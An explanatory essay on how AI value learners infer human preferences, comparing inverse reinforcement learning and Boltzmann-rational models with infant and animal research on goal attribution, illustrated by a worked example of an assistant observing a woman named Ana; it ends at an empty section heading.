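# How value learners can tell which behaviour expresses a human preference

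## Why behaviour is uneven evidence of what people want

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour or statements. Nobody can write down in advance everything a person cares about, so a machine acting on someone's behalf has to learn most of it by watching and listening. The usual methods assume that the person acts effectively to get what they want (de Font-Reaulx, 2025, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*). But people often don't. They give polite answers, leave devices on their default settings, and keep doing things years after the reason for them has disappeared, and sometimes their hand slips.

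Infants face a similar problem. Someone who touches a cup may want it, or may have knocked it over while reaching for the salt, and a baby who cannot yet ask has to tell which by watching. Developmental psychologists have spent decades studying which cues babies use to do this, and comparative psychologists have studied the same question in animals. Some of those cues might help a value learner decide which behaviour to treat as evidence of a preference.

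### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. The system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the rule is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts this with teaching a robot to scramble an egg, where it is far from clear what the scores should be.

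Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem, stating it for behaviour that is already optimal. In outline, an algorithm starts with a record of situations and what the person did in each. It picks a candidate reward function, computes how someone with that reward function would have behaved, and adjusts the candidate until the computed behaviour matches the record as closely as possible. Several reward functions can match the same record equally well, and no amount of further observation removes this ambiguity.

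The method works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have long done something similar under another name. One team inferred what Danish car owners wanted from their purchases and sales under a very high car tax, then predicted what they would do if the tax fell. Inferring what people want is worthwhile because a correct account of it still helps when circumstances change, whereas a system that simply copies their old behaviour is of little help.

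### Ana's week

Suppose an assistant watches a woman called Ana for a week, in order to learn her preferences and later act on them.

A woman never changes her thermostat from the factory setting of 21 degrees. When a neighbour asks how she is, she says "fine, thanks", though she has slept badly and her back hurts. On five mornings she drives to work by her old route, although a shorter road opened the month before. While looking for ordinary coffee in an online shop, she clicks on the decaffeinated coffee one row below. On Saturday she walks past a bakery near her home and buys her bread at another one ten minutes farther on.

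To learn anything from this, the assistant needs some assumption about how wants turn into actions. Strict optimality is no good, since a single slip would contradict it. Most value learners assume Boltzmann rationality instead: people choose better options exponentially more often, with one parameter, β (beta), for how reliably they do so. As a formula:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, compute the right-hand side for every option and divide each result by their sum.

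Suppose the farther bakery is worth 3 to Ana after subtracting the trouble of the walk, and the near one is worth 2. With β at 1, the two terms are exp(3), about 20.1, and exp(2), about 7.4, so she goes to the farther bakery 73 percent of the time. With β at 3, she goes there 95 percent of the time, and with β at 0, she chooses each bakery half the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and doubling the gap has the same effect as doubling β.

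*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) traces the formula to work by Luce and Shepard in the late 1950s. Psychologists and economists still commonly use it to model choice. Its randomness can be interpreted as the person being a bit unreliable. It can also be interpreted in what Rawat and Rust describe as the econometricians' view, where the person always chooses the best option but for reasons the observer can only partly see, such as rain or a sore foot. Under either interpretation, the person in the plain form of the model weighs the options afresh on every occasion.

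If the assistant applies this to Ana's week and treats all five behaviours as choices, it will conclude that she likes 21 degrees better than 19 or 23, that she is well and needs nothing, that she enjoys the longer drive or dislikes the new road, and that she prefers decaffeinated coffee. It will also conclude, correctly, that she prefers the farther bakery.

So the assistant gets one right out of five, and it ends the week almost certain of a preference Ana doesn't have but only mildly persuaded of the one she does. Suppose β is 2 and the assistant considers just two hypotheses about the roads, that Ana values the old one a unit more than the new one, or a unit less. She takes the old road with probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. Each drive on the old road therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 7.4, and five drives multiply them by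 about 22,000. Her single visit to the bakery gives a factor of only 7.4 on the same assumptions.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts five mornings as five separate pieces of evidence, when a routine produced all of them and Ana never compared the roads. More data of this kind makes the assistant worse, and pooling data from many people doesn't obviously help. If drivers are generally slow to take up new roads, their errors are all biased towards the old ones and don't average out.

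### What a noise parameter leaves out

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) discuss this weakness in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They point out that a fixed β treats every departure from what the person really wants as uniform random noise, whereas human departures are often systematic. A doctor who anchors on the first diagnosis in the file, for example, errs towards that diagnosis. The researchers therefore let β vary from one judgement to the next. A language model estimates how likely a given judgement is to reflect a bias, and β falls as that estimate rises. Models trained this way chose the biased answer less often than models trained in the standard way.

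If something about Ana's drive suggests habit, the assistant can then lower β for the drive and learn less from it. But lowering β can only reduce how much the assistant learns from a behaviour. With β at zero, the assistant learns nothing from Ana's click on the decaffeinated coffee, while a friend looking over her shoulder would work out that she wanted the ordinary kind.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that Boltzmann rationality describes limited human minds poorly, because a person would need a perfect estimate of every option's value to follow the formula perfectly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports a test with simulated drivers who could attend to only part of the road scene. The researchers generated 100 drives, then looked for the combination of rewards, choice noise and discounting of the future that best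 fitted them. In that scenario, even the best fit did not capture how the inattentive drivers behaved. A learner that leaves out attention would presumably still return its best-fitting rewards, even though they would not describe what anyone wants.

Researchers also can't be certain what people respond to when they choose. In much of the work on learning from comparisons, researchers show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that they prefer the one that collects more reward in it. Knox and colleagues describe a pair of clips for which this assumption fails. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but hardly anyone would prefer it. Knox and colleagues proposed scoring each clip by how far it falls short of the best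 available decisions, and this model predicted real participants' preferences better. The wants inferred from the same choices differed depending on which model was used.

### Scripts, defaults, habits and malfunctions

Each of Ana's four misleading behaviours misleads for its own reason, and the reasons need names.

Ana's "Fine, thanks" to the neighbour follows a script, a socially shared sequence of actions that people perform because of their role or the occasion. She would have said the same on a good day, so her answer contains almost no information about how she is.

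The 21 degrees is a default, the outcome if a person does nothing. It isn't clear when, or whether, Ana chose it. An assistant that logs the temperature every hour and treats each reading as a choice would count 168 choices in a week, even though she may never have opened the menu.

Ana's drive is a habit, an action triggered by its usual situation regardless of how much the person now values the outcome. She started taking the old route years ago because it was the quickest way to work, but the assistant infers from her routine that she prefers long drives.

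The wrong click is a malfunction, meaning that a slip, inability, false belief or faulty planning led to a result the person did not want. A malfunction can look deliberate. In De Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it, and his arm moves the same way in both cases. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies has good reason to suspect a mistake, but one who has just met him has no basis for telling which explanation is right.

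All four behaviours still provide some evidence. If 21 degrees had been unbearable, Ana would have found the menu, and the item she clicked by accident was next to the one she wanted. The names also don't sort behaviour cleanly, since somebody may leave a thermostat alone because 21 degrees suits them perfectly. Like an infant, a value learner has to judge how much each piece of behaviour should count without direct access to the person's thoughts.

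### How looking-time tests work

Infants can't report what they think of someone's behaviour, so psychologists use looking-time tests, in which a baby watches an event and an observer records how many seconds pass before the baby looks away. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes how the method grew out of a simpler one called habituation. Researchers show a baby the same thing repeatedly until its looking time drops to a set level, often half the starting level. Then they show something different. If the baby looks for longer again, it has noticed the change.

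In the 1980s researchers began using looking time to study what babies expect. Baillargeon and colleagues got five-month-olds used to a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then put a box in its way. The babies looked longer when the screen swung all the way through the space where the hidden box should have been than when it stopped against the box. They seemed to expect the box to go on existing. The effect disappeared when the box stood out of the screen's path. Controls like this matter because long looking is ambiguous. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), an article on the ManyBabies studies, which many laboratories run together, lists surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible meanings.

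In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward used the method to study goal attribution, which is when an observer treats a movement as aimed at an end state. Babies sat in front of a small stage with a teddy bear and a ball on it. A hand came in from the side and grasped one of the toys, say the bear, and the babies watched this repeatedly until they lost interest.

By then a baby could have learned either that the hand goes to the left or that it goes for the bear. To find out which, Woodward swapped the toys. In one test event the hand reached to the same side as before and grasped the ball, which was now there. In the other it reached to the other side and grasped the bear. A baby who had encoded the movement should look longer when the hand reaches to the new side, and a baby who had encoded the target should look longer when it grasps the ball.

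Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer at the new toy, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern. Woodward also ran the test without a person. Nine-month-olds no longer showed the pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds didn't show it when a mechanical claw closed around the toy. This counts against the explanation that babies just remember whichever toy was recently pointed out to them, because the rod pointed out a toy too. A further study ruled out the possibility that the effect came from the hand hiding part of the toy.

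Ana's Saturday walk to the bakery fits equally well with her liking its bread or liking the street. Watching her take the same walk fifty times won't show which is true, but if the bakery moves, seeing where she goes the next Saturday might.

Very young infants seem to be stuck at this point. Three-month-olds fail Woodward's test, and Woo, Liu and Spelke investigated why in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve* (2021). In their first experiment, the toys lit up when the actor touched them, to show that the reach had an effect. The twenty babies still looked about equally long at a reach for the new toy (21.5 seconds) and a reach to the new place (21.3 seconds). In the second experiment, the toys changed places during the habituation phase, and the actor reached for the same toy wherever it was. After that, three-month-olds did look longer when he reached for the other toy. They could interpret the reach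 as directed at an object once they had seen evidence that the object mattered rather than its place, which older babies apparently assume from the start.

Woo and colleagues write that many laboratories have replicated Woodward's result, but there are also failures. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, tested thirty nine-month-olds with a modified design. Woodward's two test events always paired the new toy with the old place and the old toy with the new place, so Sirois and colleagues showed all four combinations. Total looking time did not differ by toy or by place. Where the babies looked within the scene depended on the hand's familiar path, whichever toy it was heading for. The changes in design may explain some of this, since the hand started between the toys and each baby saw each event only once, whereas Woodward showed each event three times. Still,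 a robust effect should survive changes of that size, and Sirois and colleagues also cite work from several laboratories in which babies looked ahead to where the hand had gone before, not to the toy it had taken.

They suspect that babies in these experiments may be learning statistical patterns, without any idea of a goal. This is a central dispute in developmental psychology. It matters less for value learning, because a cue that reliably separates purposeful movement from other movement is useful however babies come to use it, though it does matter whether the effects are real.

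The best evidence on that question comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of what babies expect of solid objects and of people and other agents, with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. Babies looked about 25 percent longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a gap of roughly two seconds. The standardised effect was 0.29, small by the usual conventions, and 62 of the 76 studies had an effect in that direction. Visual novelty had an effect of about the same size (0.24), and critics had argued that babies respond only to whatever looks new on the screen. But babies who got used to the display faster reacted more to visual novelty and no more to unexpected events, which suggests that the two effects are separate. One test found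 publication bias and another did not, and correcting for it reduced the main effect to between 0.17 and 0.23, still clearly above zero. The average study had only 25 babies, very few for an effect this small. Looking times therefore deserve some trust where many studies agree, but not much where a claim rests on one experiment, whether that experiment is a success or a failed replication.

### Goals and preferences

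Even a perfect looking-time test of this kind would show less than a value learner needs. A goal is the end state an action is aimed at, while a preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. Woodward's actor reached for the bear with the ball in plain view, so her reach could reveal both a goal (getting the bear) and a preference (the bear over the ball).

When only one object is available, an agent's behaviour can show what its goal is without showing that it prefers that object to others. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed babies an agent that repeatedly went around a wall to reach a single object. A second object appeared only at the test. The babies still treated the first object as the agent's goal, although they had never seen the agent turn anything down. Their evidence was the detour, which made sense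 given the wall. This is an instance of the efficiency principle, the expectation that an agent takes the available path that requires the least effort to reach its goal.

If Ana's town had only one bakery, her Saturday walk would show that she wanted bread but not how she ranks bakeries. An observer can infer a ranking because a nearer bakery was open and she didn't use it. But the ranking might not be hers, since she may have walked the extra ten minutes because the neighbour had asked for a rye loaf from that shop.

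## Cues that something is an agent: bodies, self-started motion and responsiveness

Psychologists call something an agent if it controls its own actions. Ana was clearly an agent when she walked the extra ten minutes, whether she did it for her own sake or for the neighbour's. Babies can't always take it for granted that what they are watching is an agent. When a curtain stirs, a ball rolls off a table and a cat jumps down after it, only the cat has a goal. Researchers disagree about whether babies first decide that they are watching an agent and only then ask what it is trying to do, though that order seems natural.

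Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, sort the possible cues into three classes. The first is human features: eyes, a face, hands, and typically human movements such as a smile or a grasp. The second is self-propelled movement, where something starts from rest with nothing touching it, changes speed or direction abruptly, or changes shape as it moves. The third is behaviour that adjusts to circumstances, which includes reaching the same end by different routes when circumstances differ (equifinality) and taking the most efficient route available.

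Human features and self-propelled movement are evidence about what kind of thing is moving, while adjustment is evidence about a particular stretch of behaviour. These cues can conflict. Biro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which babies watched one disc chase another around a screen. The fleeing disc looks alive because it darted about unpredictably, as if self-propelled, while its pursuer could be a heat-seeking device. But the pursuer adjusted its path to follow the other disc, which suggests that the pursuer is the one with a goal.

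### Human first, agent first or neither

On the "human first" account, babies attribute goals only to things they have recognised as human. Some of its supporters think newborns can already map other people's movements onto their own. Woodward thinks babies learn gradually, through their own actions, which human movements have goals. On the "agent first" account, babies use self-propelled movement to identify agents, and once they see something move by itself, they are ready to look for its goal.

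Biro and colleagues defend a "no primacy" account, in which babies attribute a goal to anything whose movement makes sense as an efficient way to reach some end state, given the obstacles. Babies later learn that people, self-moving things and purposeful things are mostly the same things, and start to use each as a sign of the others.

Woodward's results with the rod and the claw fit "human first". So do those of Guajardo and Woodward (2004) in *Is agency skin-deep?*, where babies of seven and twelve months connected a bare hand with the object it grasped, but not a gloved hand. Other results fit it badly. Babies of six and a half months who watched a person, a humanoid robot or a plain box go around an obstacle attributed a goal to the person and the robot but not to the box. Csibra then repeated the box condition, except that the box sometimes passed the obstacle on the left and sometimes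 on the right, and six-month-olds did attribute a goal to it.

So a baby doesn't need to see a human body to identify something as an agent. A body may make this faster, since a baby can recognise a hand at once but has to watch a box for a while to see whether its route varies.

### The launched discs

If "agent first" is right, babies should not attribute a goal to an object when they see something else set it in motion. In an earlier experiment, babies attributed a goal to a disc that flew in from off screen, but they might have assumed that it moved by itself. Biro and colleagues therefore showed babies what set the object in motion.

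Babies apparently can attribute a goal to an object even when they see something else set it in motion. In one experiment, 42 twelve-month-olds watched a yellow disc roll in and hit a small red disc, which immediately flew in an arc over a column and landed beside a large blue disc. The column's height varied, and the arc always just cleared it. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers removed the column. The yellow disc hit the red one as before, and the red one either flew in its old arc or went straight to the blue disc. The babies looked longer at the arc, which was now an unnecessary detour. This suggests they had taken reaching the blue disc to be the red disc's goal. The effect was only narrowly statistically significant, and the study was run by the researchers whose theory predicted it.

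In a second experiment, the red disc's behaviour was ambiguous, because it rolled straight to the blue disc with nothing in the way. For half of the 83 babies, the red disc left the moment the yellow disc hit it. For the other half, it waited half a second after the hit, so it seemed to set off by itself. All the babies then saw three test events. In one, a column stood in the way and the red disc jumped over it. In another, the disc bumped into the column and stopped. In the last, it hopped in an arc although there was no column.

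A baby who thought the disc was trying to reach the blue one should have expected the jump, and a baby who saw it as a struck ball should have expected the bump. Neither prediction came true. Babies who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at all three events. Babies who had seen the pause looked longer at the hop, but did not distinguish between the jump and the bump.

Biro and colleagues suggest that after the pause, babies saw the disc as having a goal but couldn't tell whether it was heading for the blue disc or getting away from the yellow one. They admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards. In support, they report that the more a baby's looking time for the hop exceeded its time for the jump, the more it also tended to exceed its time for the bump, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two differences. But both differences include the baby's hop time,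 so they would correlate at about 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable.

The evidence for the difference between the groups is stronger. A half-second pause changed what the babies expected. Self-propulsion seems to make babies more likely to attribute a goal when behaviour is ambiguous, though they can attribute one without it when the movement is visibly adapted to an obstacle.

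### Responding to someone else

Self-propulsion isn't enough either. *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews experiments that Shimizu and Johnson published in 2004 and later extended with colleagues. Twelve-month-olds watched an oval object covered in green fibre repeatedly approach one of two toys, as in Woodward's test. After the toys changed places, the babies looked equally long whichever toy it approached. But if the object had first held a "conversation" with an experimenter, who spoke English and got varied beeps in reply, they looked longer when it went to the toy it hadn't approached before. The effect disappeared if only the experimenter talked or only the object beeped.

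Biro and colleagues describe the 2004 experiment a little differently. They say the object also had to turn on its axis, as if choosing between the toys, so the conversation alone would not have been enough.

Baillargeon and colleagues think babies identify agents by evidence of internal control, meaning that the thing itself chooses when and how to act. This would explain why five-month-olds attributed a goal to a self-moving box, but not to one with a long handle that ran out through the side wall, where someone might have been holding the other end.

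Well-timed replies are not enough for babies to treat an object as an agent, and it seems the exchange must also look sociable. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, showed babies of twelve and thirteen months a furry brown object that beeped and flashed in reply to an experimenter. The object then turned to one side, and the researchers measured whether the babies looked the same way. After the experimenter had a conversation with the object, the babies looked in that direction about 2.6 seconds longer than in the other over four turns. After a hand-clapping game the difference was about 2.1 seconds, though two other ways of scoring that condition found no reliable effect. In another condition the experimenter knocked two sticks together with a blank face, and the object replied with the same beeps at the same moments. The babies did not follow its turns, even when the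 experimenter had stared at it throughout.

### Chicks and apes

A twelve-month-old has had a year to learn what people and objects do, but researchers can keep chicks in darkness after hatching and test them before they have seen anything, as described in *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023). In *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) showed such chicks objects that moved by themselves and objects that moved because something had touched them. The chicks preferred to be near the ones that moved by themselves. In other experiments, inexperienced chicks favoured shapes that changed speed. Human babies are also drawn to animate motion soon after birth, according to *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* (2026).

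The attraction to self-started motion therefore doesn't have to come from experience. But a chick may stay near something without expecting it to go anywhere in particular. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (2023) sets out the usual explanation, that these preferences steer chicks towards suitable companions to imprint on. A chick could find a companion this way without any notion of a goal.

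There is better evidence of goal attribution in apes. Kano and Call (2014), in *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions*, showed 22 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans films of a hand grasping one of two objects. The objects then changed places and the hand stopped halfway between them. The apes looked ahead to the new location of the object the hand had grasped before. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, the apes made no prediction. One explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions*, is that the apes were more familiar with hands than with claws.

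In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) used characters that were new to the chimpanzees. Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo moved through a virtual landscape on a touchscreen and earned fruit by catching a virtual pig or boar. In the test trials, they always lost the prey to one of four competitors: a capuchin monkey, a macaque, a blue cube or a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape travelled to the prey, while the other two only stood next to the prey until it fell over.

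In an earlier experiment, these chimpanzees had reacted to losing against virtual animals by spitting, calling and banging on the competitor's image. The researchers now recorded whether each chimpanzee did this in each of its 240 test trials. The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes (p = 0.004), while the effect of self-propulsion fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Frustration at losing can't alone explain the difference, because they lost equally often to all four competitors. In trials where the competitor left the prey alone, they also reacted to the monkeys 24 times and to the shapes only twice.

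The paper's title claims more than this result supports. With only six animals, a p-value of 0.06 is poor evidence that self-propulsion makes no difference, and two of the six individually showed a significant effect. As Rapport Munro and colleagues acknowledge, the monkeys walked while the shapes glided, so they differed in how they moved as well as in their bodies. A chimpanzee that bangs on a picture of a monkey may also be reacting emotionally to monkeys, without having worked out what this one is trying to do.

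### Three experiments with dogs

Dogs notice self-started motion. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* (2025) describes an experiment in which dogs' pupils changed size when an object started moving on its own but not when a person dropped it. Three experiments have given three different answers about whether dogs also expect such an object to have a goal.

The earliest of these studies, *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* (Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde, 2014), adapted Woodward's test. A woman repeatedly entered a room and handled either a globe or a watering can, and the researchers then swapped the two objects. The 19 dogs who watched her looked for 6.5 seconds when she switched to the other object and 3.9 seconds when she went to the same object in its new place. Another 21 dogs saw a black box bump into the objects, pushed with a long stick by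 an experimenter behind a curtain. They looked for 4.1 seconds at a new object and 5.6 seconds at a new place, but the difference was not significant. These results suggest that dogs attribute goals to people but not to boxes.

Ten years later, Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object*, found no evidence that dogs attribute goals to either people or objects. They tracked dogs' eyes during films. The first experiment showed 13 dogs Kano and Call's hand and claw. The second showed 19 dogs a person or a self-moving box approaching a toy and kicking or bumping it. The dogs rarely looked ahead to either toy. In the second experiment their pupils, which widen with surprise, were larger when the actor took a new path than when it went for a new toy, whether the actor was the person or the box, so the dogs seem to have learned where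 the actor went rather than which toy it approached. However, the researchers' power analysis suggests that 19 dogs were probably too few to detect even a large effect on where dogs looked first.

Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, tested 80 dogs in four groups. One group watched a woman walk around a room. The other three watched a robot, either a remote-controlled car or a small rolling device. In one of these groups, a person called the robot and petted it when it came. In another, the robot started, stopped and changed speed by itself. In the control group, the robot's motion was ambiguous because it crossed the room at a constant speed while screens hid every start, stop and turn.

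Each actor then went repeatedly to one of two objects, about ten times in all, and the researchers swapped the objects' positions. On the next trial, before the actor had turned either way, the dogs looked longer at the object it had been visiting. In later trials, they looked longer at that object when the actor went to the other one than when it went to that object again. The four groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so dogs expected the ambiguous robot to keep going to the same object, as they expected the woman to.

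This result could mean that dogs attribute goals to almost anything that moves, but Gedai and colleagues offer a more modest explanation. During the ten approaches, the dogs watched the ambiguous robot start from rest and turn, so they had often seen it move by itself before the test. If this explanation is right, the experiment had no inanimate actor and can't show whether self-propulsion matters. The 2014 box, which was pushed with a stick, was perhaps closer to an inanimate actor, though it isn't clear how the dogs interpreted the stick.

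Two of the three experiments with human actors found that dogs attributed goals to them. The third had the fewest dogs and used films instead of live events. Dogs probably expect a person to return to the same object, but it is still unclear what they expect of boxes and robots.

### What a value learner could do with these cues

Ana passes every one of these tests throughout the week. She has a human body, sets herself in motion and responds to other people, whether she is clicking on the wrong coffee or walking to the bakery she likes. Only one of Biro and colleagues' three classes, adjustment to circumstances, varies much between her actions. Responsiveness could even mislead an assistant, because her scripted "fine, thanks" is a prompt, friendly reply in a familiar kind of exchange, much like the ones that persuaded the babies Beier and Carey tested.

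The cues are more useful for deciding whose behaviour is in the record. A value learner usually has a log of clicks, purchases and temperatures, and seldom sees a body. Ana may not have produced everything in the log. Her brother might use her shopping account, or a video service might start the next episode while she is asleep.

The assistant can include its doubt about who acted in its calculation. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses, that Ana values one brand of coffee a unit more than another or a unit less, with β at 2 as before. If Ana certainly bought the first brand, the purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7.4. If there is an even chance that her brother made the purchase, and he is equally likely to buy either brand, the factor drops to 2.2. If there is only a one in ten chance that it was Ana, the factor is 1.2, and the assistant learns almost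 nothing. As with her five drives to work, ten such purchases would not be ten separate pieces of evidence, because her brother may have made them all.

Events caused by software or outside forces resemble the launched disc's motion. An entry that appears at exactly six every morning, or the moment another program sends a signal, probably didn't start with Ana. If her car swerves just as its lane-keeping system switches on, the swerve is weak evidence about where she wanted to go. Looking human is a less reliable cue in a log, because software can type and click like a person.

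Behaviour with an outside cause can still serve a goal, so the assistant should not discard all of it. Babies attributed a goal to the red disc even after watching the yellow one launch it. A standing order that pays Ana's rent is also software, but it serves a purpose she gave it, so she is the agent behind the payments. The assistant should credit her with one decision, made when she set up the standing order, however many months it has been running.

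## Efficiency: does the action suit the goal and the obstacles?

If Ana finds the front door of her bakery locked, she will try the side entrance, but the standing order that pays her rent sends the same sum on the same day whatever happens. Adjustment to circumstances was the only class of cue that varied much between Ana's actions. Two psychologists in Budapest, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, have built a theory of how infants use it.

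### Action, goal and constraint

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to the end state it leads to and the constraints of the situation, such as a wall. They do this using the efficiency principle, that an agent should reach its goal by the path that takes the least effort within those constraints.

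An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the obstacles can therefore work out the third. Someone who knows the goal and sees a wall in the way can predict a detour. Someone who sees the detour and the wall can guess the goal, and someone who sees the detour and knows the goal can guess that there is a wall, even if they can't see it.

Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, argue against the simpler explanation that babies expect everything to take the shortest path. First, a path can only be the shortest path to somewhere, so a baby who expects one has already attributed a goal. Second, babies take more than distance into account. They treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they don't expect an agent to squeeze through a narrow gap just because the way round is longer.

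Babies can also infer a goal by learning which outcomes usually follow which actions, or by comparing an action with movements they can make themselves. The first method requires having seen similar cases, and the second requires a familiar movement. Judging whether an action is efficient works even when the action is new and the agent is unfamiliar, which is the situation a value learner faces when it starts working with a new user.

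None of this requires the baby to think about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates this with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a desire. Csibra and Gergely think that infants could begin with the first kind of answer, and that it is usually enough even for adults. Adults need the second kind when someone's beliefs differ from the facts, because they then have to work out what would be efficient if those beliefs were true.

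### The jumping disc

The theory grew out of an experiment that Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a large disc and a small disc with an upright rectangle between them. The large disc swelled and shrank, and the small one did the same, as if in answer. The small disc then moved towards the large one, stopped at the rectangle and went back. On its second approach, it jumped over the rectangle and came to rest against the large disc. The babies watched this until they lost interest.

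The researchers then took the rectangle away. In one test event the small disc jumped as before, though nothing was in its way. In the other it went straight to the large disc, which the babies had never seen it do. Babies usually look longer at whatever is new, but these babies looked longer at the old jump.

A control group saw the same movements, but the rectangle stood behind the small disc from the start, so the disc never needed to jump. These babies looked at the two test events for about the same time. If babies found jumps more interesting than straight lines, the control group should have looked longer at the jump too.

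Premack and Premack found the data interesting but thought the published interpretation was unsupported, and they suspected that much of the procedure was inessential. The 1995 paper had claimed that one-year-olds understand intentions, but Gergely and Csibra later conceded that an account without mental states would explain the results equally well.

They also removed the swelling, the hesitation and the other signs of life. In the version they published with colleagues in 1999, the small disc flew in over the rectangle, and the babies could not tell whether it moved by itself or had been thrown. The launched-disc experiments later removed this ambiguity by showing the throw. Babies of nine and twelve months still looked longer at the curved path once the rectangle had gone. In the control condition, the disc had room to pass under the rectangle, so flying over it was unnecessary, and the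 babies had no clear expectation afterwards. Six-month-olds did not show the effect.

### Habits of the disc or costs of the path

There are other explanations of these results that assume babies understand less. Babies might know a few rules of thumb, such as that agents keep to the ground and go straight when nothing is in the way. They might learn during the experiment that this particular disc moves efficiently. Or they might notice that the height of the jump matches the height of the barrier, without any idea of effort.

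*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports three experiments designed to separate these possibilities, each with 20 babies. In the first, a red ball with a face jumped over barriers of three different heights to reach a blue cone, always clearing them by a similar margin. In the test, a much lower barrier fell in its way, and the ball made either a low jump suited to the new barrier or one of the earlier high jumps. Both paths were curved, so a rule about straight paths would not favour either. The babies looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds and the low jump for 11.4.

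In the second experiment the barriers landed beyond the cone, so every jump was unnecessary, and babies no longer distinguished the high jump from the low one. In the third, the ball again first jumped for no reason, but in the test a low barrier stood in its way. The babies looked longer at the high jump, so they apparently expect an agent to act efficiently even if they have never seen it do so.

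The second result doesn't fit the theory well. With no obstacle, a low jump still takes less effort than a high one, so a baby who expects the least possible effort should expect the low jump. Liu and Spelke think babies suspend their expectation in that narrow setting and recover it when a new obstacle appears. That's plausible, but a simple effort-minimising account would not have predicted it.

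### Walls and goals that the babies could not see

If babies connect action, goal and constraint, they should be able to infer a missing one from the other two. *One‐year‐old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003) tested this in two experiments.

In one experiment, twelve-month-olds saw a disc jump on its way to another disc, while a screen hid the space under the jump. The researchers then lifted the screen. The babies looked longer if there was nothing behind it, which suggests that they had inferred an obstacle from the jump.

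In the other experiment, a large ball chased a small one, which slipped through a gap too narrow for the large ball, and the large ball went round the barrier. The babies did not see how the chase ended until the test, when they looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it caught up and stopped. Nine-month-olds failed in both experiments. They could use the efficiency principle when they saw the action, goal and obstacle, but could not use it to infer one that was missing.

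This second kind of inference is closest to what a value learner does, since the learner observes the action and has to infer the goal. The first kind is a reason for caution, because a person who takes a strange detour may be avoiding a wall that the learner hasn't seen.

### The same end by different routes

A disc that makes the same jump twenty times might be following a track. If it jumps high over a high wall, low over a low one and not at all when the way is clear, a track is a poor explanation, because its movements share only their endpoint. The 1995 paper already gave this pattern, called equifinality, as the basis on which infants identified the disc's goal.

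A little variation in behaviour may be enough to suggest a goal, since babies attributed one to Csibra's box once it passed the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), which reports the experiment, concludes that variability is the single most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent.

The kind of variation matters, however. Both of the box's detours were efficient. A box that moved at random would have varied its path more but given the babies less reason to think it had a goal. Nothing in the scene required the box to change sides, so strictly speaking, the detours showed only that it could choose between equally good routes. The high and low jumps are better evidence of adjustment because each suits a different wall.

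The same distinction applies to a log of someone's behaviour. If Ana buys oat milk at three different shops, depending on which is open, she probably wants oat milk. If her purchases vary for no visible reason, the assistant learns little from the variation.

### How strong the evidence is

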